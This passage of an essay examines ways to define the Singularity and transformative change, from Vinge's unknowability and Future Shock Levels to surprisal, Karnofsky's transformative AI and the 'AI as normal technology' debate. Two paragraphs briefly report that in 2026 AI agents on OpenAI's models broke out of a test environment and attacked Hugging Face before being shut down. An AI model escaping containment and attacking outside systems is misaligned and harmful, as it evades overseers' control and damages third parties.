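But he never quite gave up the strong version. He told the commentators that his intuition still favoured it. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he described himself as more firmly on the side of "not being able to see beyond than most people", and gave the example of a goldfish, which could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

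Yet Vinge kept describing what lay beyond. With his 1998 replies he included an essay, written two years earlier for a British science-fiction convention, in which he called the post-human era, in a sense, "beyond human knowing". He then imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning machines, many of them superhuman, which merge and split much as companies do and share knowledge as bacteria share genes. He introduced the scenario as "one possible flavor of unknowability" and added a "[sic]" and a smiley, so he was well aware of the irony. Someone who can describe several possible futures and judge some more likely than others can still partly foresee what is coming, which fits Hanson's image of a fog.

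### Whose horizon?

The mild version depends on what particular people can understand, whereas a wall that nobody can see past would be the same for everyone. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, and different observers have different horizons. He thought that for most people the point had already arrived, because they had no working model of the society they lived in, and that more and smarter machines would leave them about as confused as they already were.

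The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports a similar view, that past versions of our culture could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones. If that's true, the world has already passed what would count as a Singularity from the standpoint of, say, 1900, with hardly anyone noticing.

Michael Lorrey went further in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, arguing that the Singularity is only the horizon of a person's vision and that nobody will ever reach it. Faster change brings the horizon closer, but people who become more intelligent will also see further. Suppose people can foresee 20 years of change at today's pace. If the pace doubles, the same amount of change takes 10 years, so the horizon is 10 years away. If people also become able to foresee twice as much change, the horizon moves back to 20 years.

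Lorrey assumed, without giving a reason, that the two effects would roughly cancel. If the pace of change rises fourfold while people's foresight only doubles, the horizon shrinks from 20 years to 10. For someone who refuses enhancement or can't afford it, the pace rises but foresight doesn't, so the horizon shrinks to 5 years. The future could therefore stay fairly predictable for one person while becoming unpredictable for a neighbour.

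Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. An embryo becomes a child by a continuous process, but he thought the change was too large for it to be much use to call the child an enhanced embryo. This is a fair point about identity, but it doesn't show that the horizon is in the same place for everyone.

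In *Re: Singularity*, den Otter (1998) answered Lorrey on the list by defining the Singularity as the emergence of superintelligence, or as something that at least begins with it, rather than by unpredictability. Under this definition, the Singularity no longer recedes for ever but is a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away. Its date would be the same for an enhanced engineer as for a hermit. However, people would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence before they could date it, and in a soft takeoff they could argue about that for a long time.

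### Too strong or too weak

If we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we couldn't know that it would be very different from ours. It might still have parliaments, schools and traffic. The strong version of Vinge's claim, that we can know nothing about that world, would therefore rule out his own prediction that the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence arrived. A criterion for identifying transformative changes can't work if it prevents anyone from saying that a change will be transformative.

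Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the post-Singularity world, nobody has a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody can anticipate what their actions would lead to. That doesn't prove the strong version false, since the post-Singularity world may be unknowable. But anyone making plans for that world has already rejected the strong version, including Vinge, who thought that in a soft takeoff speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

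The weak version allows all of this, but "less understandable" needs a threshold. One could try to set it by asking a group of forecasters twenty new yes-or-no questions every year about the state of the world five years ahead. If they normally get 16 right but get only 10 right for one period, no better than tossing a coin, that period could count as transformative.

The result would depend heavily on the questions, since anyone could get a perfect score on whether the sun will rise. The test also has to keep the distance fixed at five years. Sandberg notes that human experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting "even without singularities", so they might do little better than chance on questions about fifty years ahead, even in ordinary times. A bad score can also have causes other than a Singularity, such as a pandemic. Hardly anyone selling airline tickets in 2019 expected passenger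 numbers to fall by about 60 percent the next year. The biggest problem for planning is that the score is available only after the five years are up.

The criterion also gives an odd result for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler described in detail what assemblers would do, including how many seconds one would need to build a kilogram of product. By the unpredictability test, every correct detail would make the technology less transformative.

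## Whether "weird" can be defined

Broderick said that events beyond the Prediction Horizon would be too weird for us to foresee. "Weird" has to mean more than "hard to foresee", since a coin toss is unpredictable but nobody finds the result weird. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had started but so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He noted that robots weren't walking the streets, most people weren't talking to AI all day, and people still died of disease.

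Thirteen months later Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported this soon after AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk also announced that the Singularity had come. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agents were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, they couldn't sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

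To settle an argument like this, a definition of "weird" would have to give the same answer no matter who applied it. The answer should also stay the same after people get used to the change. And the changes it counts as weird should mostly turn out to be important, or there is little point in watching for them.

Two inventions show the difference between strangeness and importance. In 1913 the German company BASF began making ammonia on an industrial scale from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Fertiliser made from this ammonia now helps feed roughly half the people alive, but it looks like gravel, and farmers spread it much as they had always spread manure. Since about 2004, American pet shops have sold zebrafish that glow because they carry a gene from a jellyfish or other sea creature. The fish are much stranger than the fertiliser, but almost nothing depends on them.

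### Shock

The simplest definition is that a change is weird if it shocks people. Yudkowsky proposed a scale of Future Shock Levels in 1999, on which a person's level depends on the technologies they can think about without awe, fear or blind enthusiasm. Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity* page gives these examples:

- SL0: modern technology and the modern-day world
- SL1: virtual reality, or an economy based on e-commerce
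- SL2: interstellar travel, medical immortality or genetic engineering
- SL3: nanotechnology or human-equivalent AI
- SL4: the Singularity

The Foresight Institute's short notice *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, filed under "weirdness-comes-in-degrees", told readers they had probably found their own level if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky.

The scale rates people, so anyone using it to rate a technology has to decide whose shock counts. Even rating people proved difficult. In a mailing-list thread called *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he had meant to measure what people could take in stride, but nearly everyone was using the scale for what fascinated them. Another member had suggested that New Agers would score high, but Yudkowsky put them at about SL −3 because pyramids could still impress them. The Foresight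 Institute noted that careful phrasing can also move people up the scale. A treatment that "repairs brain cells as they fail" may sound fine to someone horrified by a machine that "replaces your brain one cell at a time", even if both phrases describe the same procedure.

The blog post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* offers an explanation for why people's shock levels mostly rise over time. Suppose an ignorant futurist gives a 20 percent chance each to molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion, while a better-informed one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 percent. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average. But if each pictures only the most likely future, which leaves out every technology below 50 percent, the ignorant futurist pictures no new technology and the informed one pictures molecular manufacturing. Yet if the four technologies are independent,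 the ignorant futurist's own probabilities imply a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one arrives.

A commenter under the post thought that shock levels were about emotions instead of beliefs, and compared them to a fear of heights. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can predict that they will be less afraid by the end. This reading is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it means that shock wears off with exposure, so a change that is weird this year may not be next year. An economy based on e-commerce was at SL1 in 1999, but it probably shocks no one today.

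The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* describes a young fisherwoman who doesn't realise how thin her catch is because she never saw the catches of the past, an effect conservationists call "shifting baselines". We hardly notice automation for a similar reason, although machines wake us, make our coffee and harvest our cereal. Altman expects the same of AI, writing that in the Singularity "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and that people can adapt to almost anything. If he's right, his observation that the takeoff doesn't feel weird is very weak evidence about its size, because people would get used to a large change as well as a small one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was that it wouldn't be.

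One way around habituation is to choose an observer who hasn't had time to adapt. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, imagines bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he listed what Washington would see, including cars, the International Space Station and a phone that shows its owner's position on a map. Urban thought the shock would kill him. He calls the amount of progress needed to kill a visitor a Die Progress Unit, and he is only partly joking. Leonardo da Vinci, brought from 1500 to 1750, would probably survive. To produce a fatal shock, Washington would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from before the invention of farming, who had never seen a city or an ocean-going ship.

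Urban's 2015 essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* puts the earliest unit at more than 100,000 years, the next at about 12,000, and the latest at a couple of hundred. All three figures are guesses about how imaginary people would react, so they are weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem. If da Vinci would have died of shock in 1750, the second unit shrinks from 12,000 years to 250.

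A few real people have been visitors of roughly this kind. In 1911 a man known as Ishi, the last survivor of the Yahi people, walked out of the Californian hills after spending most of his life in hiding, and moved to a museum in San Francisco. His case isn't a clean test, because he already knew about the settlers, but he adapted to city life quickly. The anthropologists who knew him reported that crowds impressed him more than tall buildings did. He died of tuberculosis less than five years after leaving the hills.

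Urban's measure is also a poor guide to importance. The glowing fish would astonish Washington more than a bag of fertiliser would, although fertiliser matters more. He was a keen farmer who experimented with manure, so he would understand the fertiliser's use at once and be pleased with it.

### Improbability

A more exact definition uses probabilities instead of feelings. In information theory, the *surprisal* of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave it beforehand:

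surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with a 50 percent chance, such as a fair coin landing heads, carries 1 bit. One with a 5 percent chance carries 4.3 bits, and one with a one-in-a-million chance carries about 20. The surprisals of independent events add up, so three heads in a row carry 3 bits.

The calculation is easy once someone has written down a probability, and two people with the same forecast will always get the same answer. That answer also stays the same as people get used to the technology. Altman asked readers to recall how it would have sounded in 2020 to predict something close to human-level AI by 2025. Most of us can't recover that feeling, but a probability written down in 2020, such as 5 percent, would still show how unlikely the forecaster thought it was.

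The difficulty is deciding whose forecast to use. The futurist essay *Wild Cards* points out that world wars have not been entirely unanticipated, "at least not by the aggressor". The attack on Pearl Harbor carried many bits of surprise for the American sailors in the harbour and very few for the Japanese officers who had planned it.

An event can also be improbable under the leading forecast without being strange. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example in a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In 1935 a US planning commission predicted a population of 165 million by 1990, but by 1965 there were already 190 million Americans. The man who organised the reports had warned that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, and according to Revelle everyone accepted the prediction and ignored the warning.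 Anyone who trusted the figure would have given this growth a very low probability, even though it came from people having more babies and living longer, both of which had happened before.

The same year, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser (2017) ranks among the most famous and respected works of professional futurism. The book centres on a "surprise-free" projection, meaning the one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Kahn and Wiener built a "Standard World" on this projection and worked out several variations.

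A surprise-free future, in which every current trend continues, is less likely than its name suggests. Suppose a forecaster follows 20 independent trends and gives each a 90 percent chance of continuing. The chance that all of them continue is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, which corresponds to about 3 bits of surprisal. The chance that one particular trend breaks and the other 19 continue is about 1.4 percent, a ninth as large. The surprise-free future is therefore the most likely single outcome, but the forecaster should still be 88 percent sure that at least one trend will break. A surprise-free projection is a good baseline, but some departure from it is normal and doesn't show that the world has become weird.

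High surprisal doesn't show that an event matters either. If a lottery draws six numbers out of 49, every possible result has a chance of about one in 14 million, which is a surprisal of 23.7 bits. Every draw is therefore more surprising than a one-in-a-million accident, even though it changes nobody's plans except the winner's. The results could be grouped into broad outcomes, such as whether anybody wins, but then the surprisal depends on how they are grouped. *Wild Cards* defines its subject as events that are improbable, happen very quickly and have a high impact. If improbability were the only condition, the definition would include every lottery draw.

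Synthetic fertiliser would probably have a low surprisal. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told a British audience that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists found a way to use the nitrogen in air. A listener who gave them an even chance of doing so by 1930 would have been surprised by 1 bit when they succeeded. A forecaster in 1970 who gave glowing pet fish one chance in a thousand would have been surprised by about 10 bits, so surprisal, like shock, ranks the fish above the fertiliser.

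### Broken categories

People also call a change weird when it invalidates an assumption their plans depend on. Nanotechnology Now partly defines the Singularity as the time when people's social, political, cultural, technical or religious preconceptions "no longer apply". One such preconception is that each body has one mind. Vinge wondered in his 1993 essay what would happen if pieces of an ego could merge or copy themselves.

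Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and the night before an election one of the candidates makes 11,000 copies of herself. If every copy can vote, she wins. If only the original can vote, 11,000 beings who remember living in the town all their lives have no say in how it is run. Either answer would be strange, and our election laws don't cover this case because the people who wrote them never had to consider it. It would be similarly unclear who should repay a loan if the borrower split in two, or who should go to prison if a criminal did.

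Some categories would break less badly than they seem to. Pensions, inheritance and life insurance all assume that people die. If a pension fund earns 2 percent a year above inflation, it needs about £164,000 to pay someone £10,000 a year for 20 years, and £500,000 to pay them for ever. The end of death would bankrupt a fund that had planned for 20 years, but a fund three times as large could cope. (The end of inheritance might be harder on the grandchildren.)

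Paid work is a harder case, because people may disagree about whether it has ended. Altman suggests a medieval subsistence farmer would dismiss much of today's work as "fake jobs". He hopes we would say the same about jobs a thousand years from now, and is sure the people doing them will find them important. The farmer might say real work ended centuries ago, while an economist would count billions of people as employed today.

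They could agree more easily if they first chose something to measure. For example, they might say that paid work has broken down as a basis for planning once wages make up less than 10 percent of the income of a country's working-age households. Wages are the main income of most such households today, and mortgages, income tax and pensions all rely on them. The 10 percent figure is arbitrary, but an official with the accounts could tell whether wages' share had fallen below it, and the answer wouldn't change when people got used to living on something else.

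Judges would still have to list the categories in advance, because after almost any change someone can find a category that it broke. The idea that photographs need film was central to Kodak, which filed for bankruptcy in 2012, but most people gave up film without much trouble. The number of people whose plans depend on a category therefore matters too.

With those two conditions, this definition tracks importance better than definitions based on shock or improbability. The glowing fish no longer counts, because nobody's plans depended on zebrafish not glowing. Synthetic fertiliser broke a category only for the few people whose plans assumed that nitrate comes out of the ground. Revelle mentioned in *Toward the Year 2000* that Chile's nitrate business had disappeared in the First World War, which left copper as the country's only real export for a very long time. Nearly everyone else could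 think about farms and bread as they had before, although the world came to depend on the new process for much of its food. A change that breaks a widely used category is therefore very likely to be important, though some important changes may break hardly any categories.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote the book *The Weirdness of the World*, defined the closely related word "bizarre" in an earlier paper, *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014). He called a claim bizarre if it goes against common sense, meaning that most people without special training in the subject confidently believe it is false, even if they have never put that belief into words.

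Two judges could use a survey to agree on whether a claim goes against common sense, but the result would depend on when they ran it. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky remarks that we see history as a series of changes from absurd conditions, such as women not having the vote, to normal ones. Most people who lived under those conditions thought they were normal. A claim can also be bizarre without affecting anyone's plans. It goes against common sense that a clock on a mountain runs faster than one at sea level, but the difference is too small to matter to hikers.

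Schwitzgebel's definition is useful mainly because it separates strangeness from doubt. He calls a claim "crazy" only if it is bizarre and nothing compels us to believe it. Relativity's claim that time can pass at different rates for two clocks is bizarre but not crazy, because physicists have measured the difference.

### Strangeness as evidence

People often treat the strangeness of a forecast as a reason to reject it. LessWrong's entry on the *Absurdity heuristic* describes this as classing very untypical situations as impossible, and adds that it is normally very useful for detecting nonsense. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, set out three situations in which it goes wrong:

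- People know the underlying laws but go by appearances. Things normally fall, so a helium balloon seems absurd, but someone who knows why things fall can calculate how fast the balloon will rise.
- People ignore other abstract evidence, such as statistics, because the conclusion sounds silly.
- The rules of thumb themselves stop working over the period in question. Yudkowsky thought that this is usually the case over fifty years.

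He also suspected that absurdity provokes people more when it makes a plan look hopeless or suggests that somebody is cheating. It is one thing to report seeing a little blue man in the street, and another to jump off a cliff because a little blue man will catch you. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" claim that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. Engineers did so in 1915. (The suspicion of cheating was not baseless, though. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his associates.)

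Yudkowsky then made the much stronger claim that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed absurd-sounding futures did worse than if they had said "I don't know", because they ruled out what actually happened.

A commenter under the post replied that the absurd ideas we remember are a "highly self-selected sample". Suppose people made 1,000 predictions in 1900. Of the 200 that sounded absurd, 10 came true, and of the 800 that sounded reasonable, 400 came true. Only 5 percent of the absurd predictions came true, against 50 percent of the others, so sounding absurd was a very good sign that a prediction would fail. But a historian who collects only the absurd predictions that came true will have ten examples of the heuristic failing and none of it working. The commenter also remembered reading a real list of predictions from 1900 and thought that perhaps half had been about right.

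Another commenter pointed out that calling a prediction "absurd" is a very strong bet against it, and surprisal measures how badly that bet can turn out. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one comes true. Each forecaster gives all ten the same probability, and we add up the forecaster's surprisal over the ten results, including the small amount from each prediction that fails.

| Probability given to each prediction | Total surprisal |
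|---|---|
| 50 percent ("I don't know") | 10 bits |
| 10 percent | 4.7 bits |
| 1 percent | 6.8 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits |

If one in ten of the things people call "absurd" then happens, someone who takes the word to mean a 1 percent chance is overconfident but still does better than someone who says "I don't know". Someone who takes it to mean one in a thousand does about as well as the person who doesn't know. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for people who mean that a thing can't happen, but not for people who treat strangeness as a reason to lower their estimate.

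Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is a reason to start with a low probability. Suppose someone says that a new drug will let people live to 200. No such claim has come true so far, so one might begin with a chance of one in a thousand. Evidence then appears that would be 100 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, which raises the chance to about 9 percent. The claim is still probably false, but a pension fund should no longer ignore it.

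The low starting point needs a reason, such as a poor record for similar claims or a conflict with well-tested physics. Yudkowsky noted that, as far as anyone knows, no twentieth-century event that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century broke the law of conservation of energy. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions break the law as people knew it in 1850, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even the best filter therefore had to be revised, but the 1850 version would have correctly ruled out every perpetual-motion machine that anyone tried to sell in the meantime.

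Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Scott Alexander discussed this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, after he had made fun of Neom, a Saudi development that was to include a city built as a single building 170 kilometres long. He thought it was a mistake to dismiss evolution without further thought because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans, and he wanted to know how to avoid making the same kind of mistake. He thought it would be cowardly to rely on other people to correct him. His instinct about the building was fairly sound, since by 2024 officials reportedly expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres of it by 2030.

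Strangeness also can't count against a forecast if all the alternatives are equally strange. In "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", part of his essay series *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky argued that if our descendants ever spread through the galaxy, we are living remarkably early in humanity's history, whether they set out in a hundred years or a hundred thousand. He thought it would also be strange to be confident that they never will.

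But some of the views he compares are more specific than others. "Someone will build a molecular assembler by 2040" can't be more likely than "someone will build a molecular assembler", and is probably much less likely, although the two sound equally weird.

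## Comparison with earlier technologies

Another way to judge a future technology is to compare it with an earlier one whose effects are known. People who disagree about what steam engines or atomic bombs did can check the historical record, but they still have to say which feature of the precedent the new technology will match. Drexler compared assemblers with antibiotics, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and a reader could accept all three comparisons without knowing how large a change to expect.

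### Karnofsky's definition

The most cited definition of this kind comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote when Open Philanthropy was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history, and chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as those developments. He defined *transformative AI* as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as either revolution.

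Unlike Vinge's Singularity, transformative AI doesn't require a superhuman mind. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do little else. Karnofsky would count such a system as transformative, and he set aside whether it would be conscious.

He admitted that this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these tests:

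- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people come to see as the main cause of a transition on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

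Only the test about jobs and wages can be applied without deciding what is comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The other two require that judgment because they refer back to a transition "on that scale".

Measuring by jobs and measuring by wages can produce different results. In a world of ten workers, where six farm hands earn $5,000 a year each and four office workers earn $40,000 each, an AI system that could do only the office work would cover 40 percent of the jobs but 84 percent of the wages. Karnofsky accepts a majority of either, so the system would meet his standard.

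Karnofsky also makes the test more useful by fixing its list of jobs in 2016. If the list kept changing to match whatever people still did for a living, AI could take over one occupation after another and never pass. People have moved to new work this way before. Around 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of what they did, but their descendants found other jobs.

He pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. The jobs test concerns what AI could do, so if every government banned AI from the workplace, a system could pass the test in a laboratory without causing any transition.

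Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it. They had heard that AI would bring a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the difference, the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. (The agricultural revolution is missing because most of it happened before anyone kept records.)

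In a footnote, the foundation added that developments in AI might "lock in" an impact of this size long before it arrived. By 1810, the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were still to come, may have been more or less guaranteed. That is plausible, but it makes the definition hard to apply at the time, because someone looking at the same six charts in 1810 would have seen little sign of these effects.

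### Three levels

A technology can change the world a great deal even if its effects fall far short of the Industrial Revolution's. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) noted that consultants and the White House were already describing AI as "transforming" business. They proposed three levels of transformative change.

| Level | What the technology could lead to | Precedent |
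|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important areas of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, but extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

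The precedents at the middle level are *general-purpose technologies*, such as the steam engine and the computer. They start with much room for improvement, people eventually use them widely and for many purposes, and their effects spill over into other industries. The main sign that a technology has reached this level is a rise in productivity across the economy.

The levels are based on three dimensions. A change is *practically irreversible* if no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced. Abolishing electricity, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. *Breadth* is how many areas of life the change affects, which distinguishes electricity from nuclear weapons. *Extremity* is how large the change is for its time, which distinguishes the Industrial Revolution from electricity.

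A change can be practically irreversible without being important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is now almost impossible to replace, although many people think other layouts are better. Taken literally, the definition of the lowest level would count the keyboard as narrowly transformative for typing, so a grader also needs a rule about how much the affected area matters.

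They also assumed, for simplicity, that breadth and extremity rise together, though they allowed for possible exceptions. Nuclear weapons, their precedent for the lowest level, could become one. These weapons have mainly affected war and diplomacy so far, but a full-scale nuclear war could change life expectancy and income more than electricity did. Drexler's three precedents for the assembler span the whole scale, from nuclear weapons at the bottom to the Industrial Revolution at the top.

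### Grading AI in late 2026

A careful grader could call today's AI narrowly transformative, the lowest level, based on its effect on software. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million sets of changes by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that in the United States, AI writes 29 percent of functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in the programming language Python. The change would be very hard to undo, since people have downloaded copies of many AI models and nobody can recall them. The grader would go no higher because she has yet to see convincing evidence that AI has raised productivity across the whole economy.

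Her equally careful colleague might call the same systems transformative. He would point out that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level by a technology's potential effects, because nobody can be sure of its actual effects in advance. The models that write code also answer questions about law and medicine, so they could affect most areas of life even if they haven't yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that scaling up language models might plausibly lead to this level.

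Grading technologies by their potential has gone wrong before, and so has grading them by their measured effects. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity to become "too cheap to meter". Anyone grading nuclear power by its potential that year could easily have ranked it as high as electricity itself, but it became one of several ways to generate electricity. Someone in 1900 who judged electric motors by their effect on productivity so far would have ranked them too low.

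The two graders should also agree on whether they are grading the models available in October 2026 or AI as a whole, including systems that nobody has built yet. If they are grading the October 2026 models, the second grader has to argue that these models would change most of life if everybody made full use of them. If they are grading AI as a whole, they could also choose the highest level, radical transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that this would probably come from AI systems that could together do most economically relevant tasks.

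It is unclear whether a single technology could be as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and historians disagree about how much credit the steam engine deserves. AI might be an exception because it is a method that produces its own cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. Someone who rates how transformative these are separately will tend to give lower ratings than someone who rates them together.

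### AI as normal technology

The two graders disagree mainly about how much weight to give to things AI can do but people don't yet use it for. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such uses spread slowly. They made the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as normal. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, for instance, had surprised most observers.

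Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages:

- *invention*, in which researchers develop new methods, such as large language models
- *innovation*, in which companies turn the methods into applications that people can use
- *adoption*, in which a person, team or firm decides to use one
- *diffusion*, in which use spreads through society, sometimes only after firms, laws and habits have changed

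Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the later stages with software. An AI code editor is a product. Some people then use it to make simple apps for themselves, and society may eventually adapt to extremely personalised software.

Invention can be very fast, but each of the other stages has its own maximum speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but they took more than two decades. A car practising on real roads can kill someone, so developers could extend each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

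Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. Epic, which makes software for medical records, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the tool used those prescriptions as an input, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

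The electric factory is the standard precedent for how technologies diffuse. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged the whole building around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers. Each industry had to experiment to find the best arrangement.

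These stages would also apply to an assembler. Self-copying would remove one bottleneck, the time it takes to build factories, but a hospital would still want to test an assembler-built heart valve on patients for some years before trusting the design.

### The replies

Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 forecast has AI soon taking over AI research. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones set the pace. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. Alexander, a doctor himself, cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and thought the figure sounded right.

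Alexander also doubted that AI must learn slowly from experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. Self-driving cars took that long because AI systems learn much less from each hour of driving than people do, and he saw no reason why that should last.

Most importantly, the AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than by everyone. AI companies have little regulation to slow them down and know how to use their own models. If those models speed up AI research, it hardly matters that other organizations, such as hospitals, are still evaluating them.

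Alexander is right that a sepsis tool is a poor guide to how fast chatbots spread. But his figures mostly count people who use AI at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why that can mislead. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The study behind these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which is what we would expect if AI made workers a quarter more productive while they used it.

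Alexander replied that hours of use don't measure importance either, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That's fair, and it suggests that the two sides are partly measuring different things. If half of a country's hospitals double their output and the other half don't change, total output rises by only half. The slow hospitals hold down economy-wide productivity, but they have no such effect on who builds the most powerful AI. Slow adopters therefore matter a great deal to the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, which depends on breadth, and much less to a takeoff that begins inside one company.

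Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that Alexander had mostly talked past them. They don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are in the outside world and a better technical design can't remove them. They added that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. This follows from their argument, but it leaves unclear what evidence should make someone more sceptical.

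In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI". They meant AI that can learn, adapt and work with other AI systems at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone builds and deploys such AI within ten years, their view of AI as normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful.

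The line is drawn there because weaker AI leaves some work for people. When it takes over a task, the people who used to do it can move to another, and the remaining work limits the overall pace. Strong AGI could also move to the remaining work, and would learn it faster than people could.

The statement doesn't settle how likely strong AGI is. AI 2027 held that it would more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides also wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work on its own for long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 do not fit that description easily.

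### Ideas and the capacity to absorb them

The same argument came up on the Extropians list on 7 September 1998. Finney suggested that economic growth might be a poor measure of progress once computers overtook human brainpower, because laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could while others hung back. He called the strain between them "social shear", and noted that such strain in materials often ends in a sudden break.

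Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the speed at which society could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth. Narayanan and Kapoor argued something similar 27 years later.

Finney and Hanson could both be right. Suppose a typical hospital can absorb 10 useful ideas a year and an AI company can absorb 500. If laboratories produce 100 ideas a year, the hospital takes up 10 and the company takes up all 100. If laboratories produce 1,000, the hospital still takes up 10, as Hanson would expect, though it can choose better ones, and the company takes up 500. The company now takes up 50 times as many ideas as the hospital, compared with 10 times as many before, and this widening gap is Finney's shear.

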